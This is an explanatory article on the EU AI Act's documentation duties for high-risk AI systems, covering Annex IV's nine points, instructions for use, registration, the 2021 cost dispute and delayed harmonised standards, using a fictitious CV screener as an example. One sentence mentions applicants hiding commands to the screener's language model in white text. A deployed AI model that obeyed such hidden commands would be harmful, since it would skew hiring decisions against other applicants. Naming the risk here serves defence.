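# The EU AI Act's technical documentation duties for high-risk AI systems

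## What providers must write down, and who reads it

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Parliament and Council amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict rules for high-risk systems, and leaves most other uses largely unregulated. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in areas listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. Others are high-risk because they are, or are safety components of, products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. According to the European Commission's timeline, the strict rules start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III group and eight months later for the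 Annex I group.

Most of these rules bind the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the company or public body that uses the system in its work. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains both definitions. The provider of a high-risk system must produce a technical file for the authorities (Article 11 and Annex IV) and instructions for use for the deployers (Article 13).

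The technical file comes from product-safety law. Manufacturers of machines or protective helmets have long had to assemble the drawings, calculations, test reports and risk analysis that together show why a product meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and keeps the file in case an inspector asks for it. Customers normally never see it. This way of regulating dates from the EU's "new approach" of 1985, in which the law states essential requirements and technical standards fill in the detail. The Council of the EU (2026) still names that approach as the basis of the rules on machinery and batteries. The law firm Hogan Lovells finds the same principles in Article 11.

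The duty's other source is voluntary documentation proposed in academic papers. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that dataset creators answer a standard list of questions: why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and which uses suit it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed something similar for trained models. A model card runs to a page or two and gives the model's intended use, test data and performance, with separate figures for groups such as women and men. Researchers meant these documents to accompany the dataset or model so that users and outsiders could read them, whereas the product file is compulsory and confidential.

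### The technical file in nine points

A provider must complete the file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date afterwards. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give the authorities and notified bodies (outside organisations officially authorised to check systems before sale) enough information to judge this for themselves. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, and a company whose AI is part of a regulated product writes one file covering both the Act and the law on that product. The file must contain at least the nine points of Annex IV. The Commission can amend these as technology changes, but they have not changed since legislators agreed them in 2024. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the amending law, shows changes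 to Annexes I and VIII and a new Annex XIV, but no changes to Annex IV.

Suppose a firm with 60 employees sells a CV screener. The software reads a job advert and the applications, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and ranks them for a recruiter. It is built on a large language model that the firm rents from another company. The screener is high-risk because hiring is on the Annex III list, and the firm is its provider. The firm, the tool and every figure for it are fictitious.

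Point 1 of the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a general description of the system. The firm gives its name, the version (3.2, and how it differs from 3.1) and the intended purpose, which is to rank applicants for office jobs for a recruiter who makes the decision. It states which hiring software the screener connects to, which versions of other software it needs, what hardware it runs on, and that customers reach it through a website or an API (a connection for other programs). It also describes the recruiter's screen, which Annex IV lists in both 1(g) and 1(h), and attaches the instructions for use. The intended purpose deserves the most care, because the firm has to measure accuracy and risk against it. If that purpose covers only office jobs, the firm doesn't need test results for nurses, but it can't sell the screener to hospitals for hiring them.

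Point 2, on how the firm built the system, is by far the longest. The firm records that it trained the rented model further on 180,000 past applications and added a program that turns the model's output into a score. It also explains its design choices and the assumptions behind them. For instance, the screener learns to agree with recruiters' past shortlists, which assumes that those shortlists were sound. The firm must record any trade-offs it made in order to comply, such as hiding names and photographs, which narrowed the gap between men and women but lowered accuracy by a percentage point. It must also describe the architecture, the computing power used in development (900 hours on graphics processors), the measures for human oversight, any changes planned in advance (such as retraining every three months) and cybersecurity. A CV screener needs at least one unusual protection, against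 applicants who hide commands to the language model in white text on a white page.

Point 2(d) of Annex IV adopts the academic term "datasheets". The provider must set out, where relevant, "the data requirements in terms of datasheets", including the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it. Several of these requirements correspond to questions that Gebru and colleagues wanted answered. The firm can provide this information for its 180,000 applications, which came from 14 client companies in four countries between 2019 and 2025; men sent 61% of them, and people aged 50 or over only 9%. It probably can't do the same for the underlying language model's training text, because it did not collect that text and may never have seen a description of it. Point 2(a) requires the firm to explain how it used and modified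 a pre-trained system, but Annex IV doesn't specify how much information the datasheet must include about that system's own training data.

The firm depends on its supplier for the rest. Article 25(4) of the Act obliges the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs to comply, and since the Omnibus a company that breaks this rule risks a fine. The supplier also has a separate documentation duty under Article 53, which concerns general-purpose models rather than high-risk systems. According to *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026), this duty includes information for authorities and downstream integrators, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

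Testing comes under point 2(g). The firm describes its procedures, its test data and its metrics, including those for potentially discriminatory effects, and adds the test logs and reports, which the people responsible have to date and sign. The results feed into point 3, on capabilities and limitations, where the firm must state the expected accuracy overall and for the specific groups on whom it means the system to be used. Suppose that three experienced recruiters judged 12,000 test CVs suitable or unsuitable, and that the firm compared the screener's verdicts with theirs:

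| Applicants | CVs in the test | Screener agreed with the recruiters | Suitable applicants it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12,000 | 87% | 10% |
| Men | 6,000 | 88% | 8% |
| Women | 6,000 | 86% | 12% |
| Under 50 | 10,000 | 88% | 8% |
| 50 and over | 2,000 | 81% | 19% |

The screener's accuracy differs by only two points between women and men, but it rejects suitable women 1.5 times as often as suitable men. This is why point 4 matters. It requires the firm to describe why its performance metrics are appropriate for this particular system, and a firm that had reported only the third column would struggle to do so. Point 3 also covers foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and specifications for the input. The firm might write that the screener gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, which hurts parents, and that it handles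 typed CVs in English, German and French but not scans.

Under point 5, the firm describes its risk management system, including which harms it foresaw, how serious it judged them and what it did about them. Point 6 is a record of changes over the system's life. Under point 7, the firm lists the harmonised European standards it applied or, if it applied none, describes its own solutions in detail. Point 8 is a copy of the signed declaration of conformity. Point 9 covers monitoring after sale and includes a monitoring plan. For example, the firm might compare scores by sex and age every quarter at each client that agrees to share data. The Commission has to publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027, which would leave the firm three months.

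### What the deployer receives

An employer that buys the screener has no right under Article 11 to see the file. It gets the instructions for use, which must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. In them, the firm gives its contact details, the intended purpose, the accuracy it measured and the conditions that lower it. It warns of foreseeable misuse that could harm applicants' rights, such as treating a score of 60 as an automatic cut-off. It explains what the screener can show a recruiter about the reasons for a score, and how the recruiter should check and overrule the ranking. It also states what hardware and maintenance the system needs, how long the firm expects it to last, and how to store and read its logs.

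Because point 1(h) of Annex IV puts the instructions inside the file, the deployer learns nothing that the authorities cannot also read. Much of the file has no counterpart in the instructions:

| Fact about the CV screener | Required in the instructions | Required in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Overall accuracy, with its metric | Yes | Yes |
| Known risks to applicants' rights | Yes | Yes |
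| Human oversight measures | Yes | Yes |
| Planned retraining | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy by sex and age | "When appropriate" | Yes |
| Origin and make-up of the training data | Relevant information, "when appropriate" | Yes, as a datasheet |
| Design choices, assumptions and trade-offs | No | Yes |
| Computing power for development | No | Yes |
| Signed test reports and logs | No | Yes |
| Reasons for the choice of metrics | No | Yes |
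| Risk management system | No | Yes |
| Plan for monitoring after sale | No | Yes |

The words "when appropriate" matter because performance by group is the core of a model card. The provider first decides whether its group figures are appropriate for the instructions, although an authority may later disagree. It is hard to think of a good reason to leave them out for a hiring tool, but a firm whose product turns away 19% of suitable older applicants has a commercial incentive to do so.

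### Who gets to read the file

In most cases the provider is the first reader of the file, and quite possibly the only one. Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check before sale that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers carry out this check themselves for all the uses in Annex III except biometrics. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the procedure, lists three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system (its documented procedures for design, testing and monitoring) complies with Article 17. It examines its technical file against the Act's requirements. It also verifies that its design process and monitoring after sale match the file. The CV firm can therefore sign the declaration and start selling without sending its file to anyone.

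Providers of biometric systems such as face recognition need a notified body to assess them unless they have fully followed harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. For regulated products, the assessment follows the procedure set by existing product law, which may or may not require an outside assessor.

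After the sale, the documentation's readers are the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 21* requires the provider, on a reasoned request, to give an authority everything necessary to demonstrate conformity, in a language the authority can easily understand, together with any automatic logs the provider controls. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority also gets full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data where its task requires it, through a remote connection if necessary. It can then check in the data itself whether 9% of the applications came from people aged 50 or over, as the documentation states. The authority can get the source code only if it needs it to assess conformity and has either exhausted the tests and audits that the data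 and documentation allow or found them insufficient.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also see the file. For a hiring tool, the most interested reader may be the national equality body. Since the Omnibus, these bodies request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider if it does not hold them.

If the national authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the rented language model, it can ask the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, for help. The office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days (European Commission, *Article 75*). The same article shifts more power to the AI Office by making it, with some exceptions, the sole supervisor where one company develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. So a national authority would examine the small firm's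 screener, but the AI Office would examine a screener from the maker of the language model.

Everyone who obtains the file in an official capacity must protect the trade secrets in it, including source code. *Article 78*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, also allows authorities to request only strictly necessary data and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. The rules are strictest for police, immigration and asylum authorities that build their own high-risk systems. Their files stay on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read or copy them.

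The Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* requires the provider to keep the file, the quality management records and the declaration of conformity available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. A provider whose file is missing or deficient can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request, it can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1%. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and mid-sized ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. With a turnover of €8 million, the CV firm risks at most €240,000 for a bad file and €80,000 for a misleading answer. A company with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million and €20 million.

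### What the public can look up

These rules never make the technical file public. The instructions for use often do become public, through a database that the Commission must run for the high-risk systems in Annex III. Providers register there before they start selling, and the European Commission's *Article 71* requires the entries to be open to everyone, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the CV firm would submit its contact details, the intended purpose, a concise description of the screener's inputs and operating logic, the countries where it sells the system, a copy of the declaration of conformity and the electronic instructions for use (point 12). The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page for the database also tells providers to have the declaration and the instructions ready.

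Anyone could go online and read something close to a model card for the CV screener. It would give the system's purpose, limits and measured accuracy and, if the firm judged them appropriate, the figures for women and for people over 50. The same is true of systems that mark exams, score borrowers or assist judges.

Point 12 exempts providers of AI systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control from submitting the instructions. The European Commission's *Article 49* places these systems in a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open, and even there the entry omits the description of the operating logic. Biometric systems share the exemption when they are used in those areas, but the wording does not seem to cover uses such as a shop's emotion-recognition camera. Safety systems for power, water, gas and road traffic go into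 national registers, and Article 49 does not specify whether the public may read them. AI in medical devices, lifts and other regulated products has to be in the database only if its use is also on the Annex III list.

Some providers will conclude that their system poses no significant risk and so is exempt from the high-risk rules, even though its use is on the Annex III list. They must still register the system, but without instructions for use. The Omnibus shortened these providers' registration entries by deleting two points of Annex VIII: the summary of the provider's grounds for its conclusion and the list of countries where it sells the system. The entries now chiefly give the system's purpose and the legal condition the provider relies on. The Omnibus did not change the entries for high-risk systems.

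Deployers register their use of a system only if they are public bodies or act for one. A rejected applicant could look up the screener's instructions in the database, but not which private employers use it. Applicants have to learn that from the employer, which has a separate duty under Article 26 to tell them that a high-risk system helped to assess them.

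## 2021–2024: the proposal, the dispute over cost and the negotiated text

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, with the documentation duty almost in its present form. Annex IV already listed eight of today's nine points, including the datasheets and the accuracy figures for specific groups. The proposal also already required providers to put the instructions for use into a public database, with an exemption for policing and migration control. It was stricter than the final law on one point. The instructions had to state how well the system performed for the groups on whom the provider meant it to be used, whereas the final law requires this only "when appropriate".

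### Why the Commission chose a file for inspectors

The Commission explained its choice in an impact assessment, which the Council of the EU circulated to the member states. The assessment began with the problem that existing law is difficult to enforce against AI. People cannot see how a neural network arrived at a result, so a rejected applicant may never notice discrimination and an inspector struggles to prove it. Companies had published many ethical principles, but no regulator had the power to check whether they followed them. The Commission added that customers would need an extraordinary amount of time to find out which principles applied to which product.

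The Commission's impact assessment compared five options: a voluntary label, separate laws for particular uses, binding rules for high-risk systems, the same rules with voluntary codes for all other systems, and binding rules for all AI. The Commission preferred the fourth and took the enforcement mechanisms, including the compulsory technical file, from product-safety law. The file helps inspectors but does little for customers. The Commission does not seem to have considered publishing it, since publication is neither among the five options nor in the list of rejected variants.

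It did defend the public database, arguing that public trust and the enforcement of fundamental rights would suffer without it. It said there was little value in registering AI inside lifts or medical devices, partly because some product laws already require registration.

The Commission also decided against outside checks for every high-risk system, because expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. That left national authorities to check most of the files. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that they might need 1 to 25 full-time posts per country, and a country with one post could review few files.

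Companies had already objected to documentation in 2020, when the Commission consulted on its White Paper on AI. They argued that record-keeping would slow development and expose trade secrets, that storing datasets could breach copyright and data protection law, and that business customers already received the information they needed. Still, 83% of respondents called record-keeping important or very important, although this was the lowest score among the six items in the survey. The proposal partly met the companies' objections. The White Paper had suggested that firms might have to keep the datasets themselves, whereas Annex IV asked for a description of the data, although authorities could still demand access to the data itself.

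### What the paperwork would cost

Nearly all the figures in the argument over cost come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone produced for the Commission. The study used the Standard Cost Model, a common way to estimate the cost of red tape. It listed the tasks each requirement would create, took the minutes per task from a German government table, multiplied the time by an hourly wage of €32, and added staff and purchase costs. Its reference system costs €170,000 to develop. The estimates cover the five requirements in the White Paper because the text of the Act was not yet final.

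| Requirement | Cost per system | Did the Commission count it as a new cost for providers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because it falls on the user |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because a working product needs it anyway |
| Total | €29,277 (17% of development cost) | €10,780 (6%) |

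The Commission deducted about a third from its smaller total for work that companies would do without any law. This left €6,000 to €7,000 per system, which it described as 4–5% of the development cost, although 3.5–4.1% would be closer. It then applied that 4–5% to its highest forecast of European AI investment in 2025, €65 billion, and assumed that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk. This produced an estimate of €100 million to €500 million, plus around €100 million for outside checks.

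The €4,390 for documentation consists of €3,200 for one-twentieth of a data officer's year and €1,190 for 37 hours of other work. Renda and colleagues allotted three and a half of those hours to documenting how the developers programmed and trained the system, the subject of the longest point in Annex IV, and 13 to protecting confidential information. They counted disclosing the origin and characteristics of the training data under the data requirement and allotted it 48 minutes, which looks far too short for the CV firm's 180,000 applications.

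The study also contains higher figures. It added 150 hours, or €4,800, for a file that an outside assessor will review, based on the time it takes to document a laptop. A medical-device expert consulted for the study said a small firm's file could cost €10,000 to €30,000, including internal testing. The Commission used the €4,390 figure. None of these estimates includes the cost of outside lawyers, and experts at the study's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI staff. The study kept that rate because it was the EU average for the sector.

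### Where the €31 billion came from

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Washington-based Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published a very different estimate in Mueller's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe*. Mueller wrote in a press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that the annual cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025, AI investment would fall by almost 20%, and a small or mid-sized firm could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system.

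The €31 billion is easy to reconstruct. Renda and colleagues projected the cost for each year under several assumptions, and their highest EU figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion. Those figures assume that every AI system in the EU has to comply and that no company already does any of the work. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), the think tank objected to both assumptions. The study's own numbers for 2025 show how much each of them matters, with each row below adding one assumption to the row above:

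| Assumption | EU cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems must meet all five requirements, and companies start from nothing | €11.4 billion |
| Only 10% of systems are high-risk | €1.1 billion |
| Companies would do 36% of the work anyway | €0.73 billion |
| Only data, documentation and information count as new costs | €0.27 billion |

The last figure falls within the Commission's range and includes about €110 million for documentation. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about the share of AI systems the law covers. Mueller more or less conceded this in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), saying that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". His report classed about 35% of the economy as high-risk by adding up whole sectors such as education and health. CEPS replied that the Act covers only particular uses within those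 sectors. In education, for instance, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not timetable planners.

CEPS clearly has the stronger argument. Even if 35% of AI spending were high-risk, the five-year total would be about €11 billion, not €31 billion. But the 10% share is also an assumption, and Renda and colleagues admitted that the real share was unknown. Their discount for work that companies do anyway is also uncertain, because they derived it from how heavily each sector uses data and assumed that most sectors would largely catch up with the IT industry by 2025.

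### The €400,000 small firm

Mueller's critics were less convincing on the cost to a single firm. The largest item is the quality management system, which the Act requires in addition to the technical documentation. Renda and colleagues, relying mainly on a medical software expert at Philips, estimated that a firm with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and get its first product assessed, plus €71,400 a year to run the system.

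CEPS accused Mueller of misquoting the study and suggested that he had added the two upper figures himself, but the study itself adds them, giving a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450. Mueller's mistake was the size of the firm. The Center had applied the estimate to firms with up to 50 people, whereas an EU official told Tech Monitor that it was a maximum for companies of 100. For a firm of 50, the study gives €216,000 to €319,000.

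Commission staff also defended leaving quality management out of the cost estimate. They told the reporter whose work ITIF republished that including it would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have it. That is plausible for makers of medical devices, whose customers and regulators have long expected it, but much less plausible for a start-up that sells hiring software. Renda and colleagues themselves thought small firms were less likely to have a quality management system in place.

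If the CV firm, which has 60 employees, has no quality management system, the study's formula puts its first-year compliance cost at about €225,000 to €335,000. The firm assesses its own product, so it can skip the outside audits, which lowers the cost to €162,000 to €242,000. Documenting the screener accounts for €8,000 to €24,000 of that, or between a twentieth and a tenth. On these figures, complaints about the cost of compliance mostly concern the quality management system required by Article 17 rather than the technical documentation required by Article 11.

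Even the Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 would be a lot for the smallest firms. According to the impact assessment, a business with fewer than ten employees produces €69,000 of value a year on average, so one high-risk system would cost it about a tenth of that. The Commission still refused to exempt small companies, because a small software firm can affect millions of people. It offered them officially supervised test environments, advice and lower assessment fees, but they would have to prepare the same technical documentation as everyone else.

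Neither side estimated the benefits. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the EU study for this omission. The study estimated only the cost of compliance, leaving out, among other things, higher prices for consumers and any gain in public trust. The dispute therefore established roughly what a file might cost, but not whether the benefits would justify that cost.

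### Three texts and a compromise

The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022. Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. Neither questioned the file as such, but they disagreed with the Commission, and with each other, over its details:

| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the file | Eight points | Essentially the same eight points | Adds, among other things, the suitability of the performance metrics and the system's energy use |
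| Transparency to deployers | Performance by group required | Performance by group only "when appropriate" | Performance by group required; deployers must understand the system well enough to explain its decisions |
| Relief for SMEs | None from the file | Equivalent documentation, unless the authority finds it inappropriate | Equivalent documentation, if the authority approves it |
| Listed systems that escape the duty | None | Those whose output is purely accessory to a decision and unlikely to create a significant risk | Those that pose no significant risk of harm; the provider notifies the authority, which has three months to object |

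Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. They added Parliament's point on performance metrics to the required contents of the technical documentation, bringing the list to nine points, and dropped its point on energy use. They also adopted the Council's wording "when appropriate" for the instructions for use. Parliament's proposal on explaining decisions became a separate right for people affected by certain decisions involving high-risk systems to ask the deployer for an explanation.

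The negotiators adopted neither version of the rule for small firms. The Act as first published, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 11 Technical documentation* (2024), lets SMEs provide the elements of Annex IV in a simplified manner, using a form that the Commission has to draw up. This clause replaced "equivalent documentation", under which a small provider could have argued that a thorough model card and its test reports met the same objectives as Annex IV. SMEs still have to cover every applicable point, though more briefly, but they don't have to persuade an official that their own format is good enough. Notified bodies must accept the form.

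The exemption combines ideas from Parliament and the Council. A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies and records its reasons. The final text dropped Parliament's three-month check. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however. The CV screener scores individual applicants on their work history, so its maker can't use the exemption.

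### What industry and campaigners wanted

Industry groups repeatedly raised the cost for small companies. In November 2023 DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's main trade association in Brussels, joined national associations in warning that compliance for one AI product could cost a firm of 50 people more than €300,000. That is close to the top of the range in the study by Renda and colleagues. The figure is for a firm that has no quality management system and pays for outside audits, though most systems on the Annex III list do not need such audits.

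The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, wanted the makers of large AI models to do part of the compliance work, so that it would not all fall on the small firms that build products with those models. A possible objection is that a model maker cannot know every way its customers will use the model, and so cannot document the risks of each use. Under the deal, the model maker therefore documents the model, while a firm that uses it to build a CV screener documents the screener.

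Civil society groups wanted more of the documentation made public. In November 2021, European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other organisations called on legislators to require deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and to publish the results. They also wanted the public database to show who uses each system and for what.

The Commission had already rejected a compulsory assessment of this kind in its impact assessment. It argued that deployers normally have to carry out a data protection impact assessment anyway, and that this can cover other fundamental rights. That is a fair point about duplicate work, but it does not address the demand for publication, because data protection law does not oblige anyone to publish those assessments.

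The campaigners got part of what they asked for. Under the 2024 Act, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the effects on fundamental rights. Public bodies must also include a summary of the assessment when they register their use of a system. A private employer that buys the CV screener does not have to make an assessment.

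## 2023–2026: the European standards meant to make the duty workable

Annex IV lists the subjects a provider must document but seldom specifies how thoroughly. The CV firm has to report its system's accuracy and justify its choice of metric, but the Act does not specify how many test CVs are enough or whether agreement with recruiters is a sensible metric. The legislators left such questions to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

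### How a standard gains legal force

The process starts with a formal request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards organisations from 34 countries. They may decline, but if they accept, their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. According to the Commission's page on AI standards, experts join the committee by applying to their national standards body. CEN and CENELEC then open the finished draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. After that the members hold a formal vote, and ratification turns the draft into a European standard, though it has no legal effect under the Act yet.

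The Commission next assesses the standard. It sometimes hires consultants for this, but it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it relies on its own AI Office and research centre for AI standards. Among other things, the officials check whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether someone else could reproduce the tests. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means an authority has to prove that the provider breaks the requirements the standard covers. National governments and the European Parliament can still object to the standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

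This affects point 7 of the file, which lists the standards applied. If the Commission had cited a standard on datasets, the CV firm could follow it and name it under point 7, and an inspector who thought the 180,000 applications unsuitable would have to prove it. Without such a standard, the firm has to explain in the file how it judged the data, and the inspector may disagree.

In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance with product-safety law. Point 7 does allow a firm to use its own methods instead, but a firm of 60 people may struggle to devise and defend one for every requirement.

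### Ten subjects, and no standard for the file

The Commission made its first request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. It replaced that request on 23 June 2025, partly to match the final text of the Act and partly because CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) keeps the original ten subjects. The last column below shows where each would help a provider with its documentation:

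| Subject of the standard | Article of the Act | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Point 5 of the file |
| Datasets | 10 | Point 2, including the datasheet |
| Logging | 12 | The part of the instructions that deals with logs |
| Information for deployers | 13 | The instructions for use |
| Human oversight | 14 | Point 2 and the instructions |
| Accuracy | 15 | Points 3 and 4 |
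| Robustness | 15 | Test reports under point 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Point 2 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 | Point 9 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | The provider's or notified body's check of the file |

Article 11 is missing because the Commission did not request a standard on technical documentation. It told CEN and CENELEC to cover Article 11 fully in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. This makes some sense, since much of the file consists of the results of other work. A provider that follows a standard on risk management, for example, will already have most of what it needs for point 5. But no standard is meant to show what a complete file looks like. By contrast, the instructions for use have their own item, which must cover every element of Article 13.

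The item on accuracy could change the file most. The Commission wants standards that make providers select, declare, measure and validate their accuracy metrics, considering the risks to people's rights. It defines accuracy as the system's ability to perform its task, and warns against confusing this with the narrower statistical measure also called accuracy. Under that definition, the CV firm could choose either its rate of agreement with recruiters or its rate of wrongly rejected applicants as a metric.

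A standard might settle which metric to use, because the Commission also asked for metrics for particular kinds of system "where justified". But it accepted that the standards cannot always consider every intended purpose and may instead offer providers a range of solutions to choose from, so a provider could well end up picking its own metric.

The Commission set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the request, and gave CEN and CENELEC the first two months to update their work programme. They adopted the first standard almost a year late. The request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the rules for Annex III systems start. A harmonised standard is by definition one that the Commission has requested, so the Commission will presumably have to extend or replace the request if any drafts are unfinished when it expires.

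### The first standard, EN 18286

The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October 2026 after the Commission cited it. Quality management was the largest item in the dispute over compliance costs, so a clear standard could save small firms a good deal of work.

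EN 18286 mainly helps a provider show compliance with Article 17, which concerns the provider's own procedures. This legal effect is much narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it says the standard "changes everything". The CV firm would still have to show that the screener itself meets the requirements on risk, data, accuracy and so on, and it would have to describe its own solutions for these until the Commission cites further standards.

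CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for EN 18286, reproduces part of the draft that CEN opened to public enquiry in October 2025. The draft covers a system's whole life, including design, testing, data management, suppliers, updates and serious incidents. It defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 also includes customers' expectations.

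The Commission had found ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, unsuitable because it uses a different concept of risk and has different aims. Following ISO/IEC 42001 therefore doesn't give a company a presumption of compliance with Article 17, although the draft of EN 18286 includes a table of corresponding clauses.

The draft does much less for the technical file. It lists technical documentation among seven essential requirements and lets the provider meet each one with cited standards, specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards or its own solution. Its clause on product documentation takes up less than a page in a draft of more than 50. Unless JTC 21 greatly expanded that clause before the final vote, it can hardly explain how detailed a datasheet should be or what counts as a good reason for choosing a metric.

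The arrangement is nearly circular, because the Commission wanted this standard to cover Article 11, but the draft refers providers to other cited standards. The CV firm would get a framework for managing its documents but would still have to work out most of their contents from Annex IV.

### The drafts still to come

In October 2025 the risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still a working draft, but JTC 21 had already copied definitions of risk, harm and fundamental rights from it into the draft of the quality management standard, EN 18286. If the committee changes those definitions before it finishes prEN 18228, it may have to revise EN 18286 too.

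When CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286 in 2026, it described the standard as one of the first in a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity, logging and "other critical areas". Those other areas presumably include datasets and information for deployers, because the Commission requested standards on both, but CEN-CENELEC gave no title or date for either. This uncertainty is a problem for the instructions for use, because a standard would be the obvious place to explain when it is "appropriate" for them to include performance figures for specific groups.

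Part of the delay comes from the quality of the drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together. The subject is also new, and JTC 21 has to turn legal terms such as fundamental rights into requirements that an engineer can test.

In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten the procedure so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments. Second, there would be no formal vote if the public enquiry went well.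 JTC 21 would address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it would start work on immediately after publication.

CEN-CENELEC defended the plan as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. But the change removes much of the enquiry's purpose, because the committee normally works through the comments before the vote. Under the shortened procedure, an equality body could point out a serious flaw in a draft and CEN-CENELEC could still publish it unchanged. The Commission could then refuse to cite the standard, but that would cause further delay. EN 18286 apparently did not need the shortened procedure, since CEN's catalogue records that a formal vote on it closed on 11 June 2026.

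Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications when standards are missing or deficient. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance could help the CV firm write its file, but it would not shift the burden of proof to the authorities as a cited standard does. The legislators instead postponed the rules, and the recitals of the Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, mention the delayed standards.

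### A closed committee

On 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies their disclosure. The Court overturned the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations copies of several harmonised standards, along with a 2021 judgment that had upheld the refusal (Euronews, 2024). Standards bodies normally sell these documents, and EN 18286 is on sale as a PDF. Now that the Commission has cited that standard, anyone should also be able to request it under the EU's rules on access to documents.

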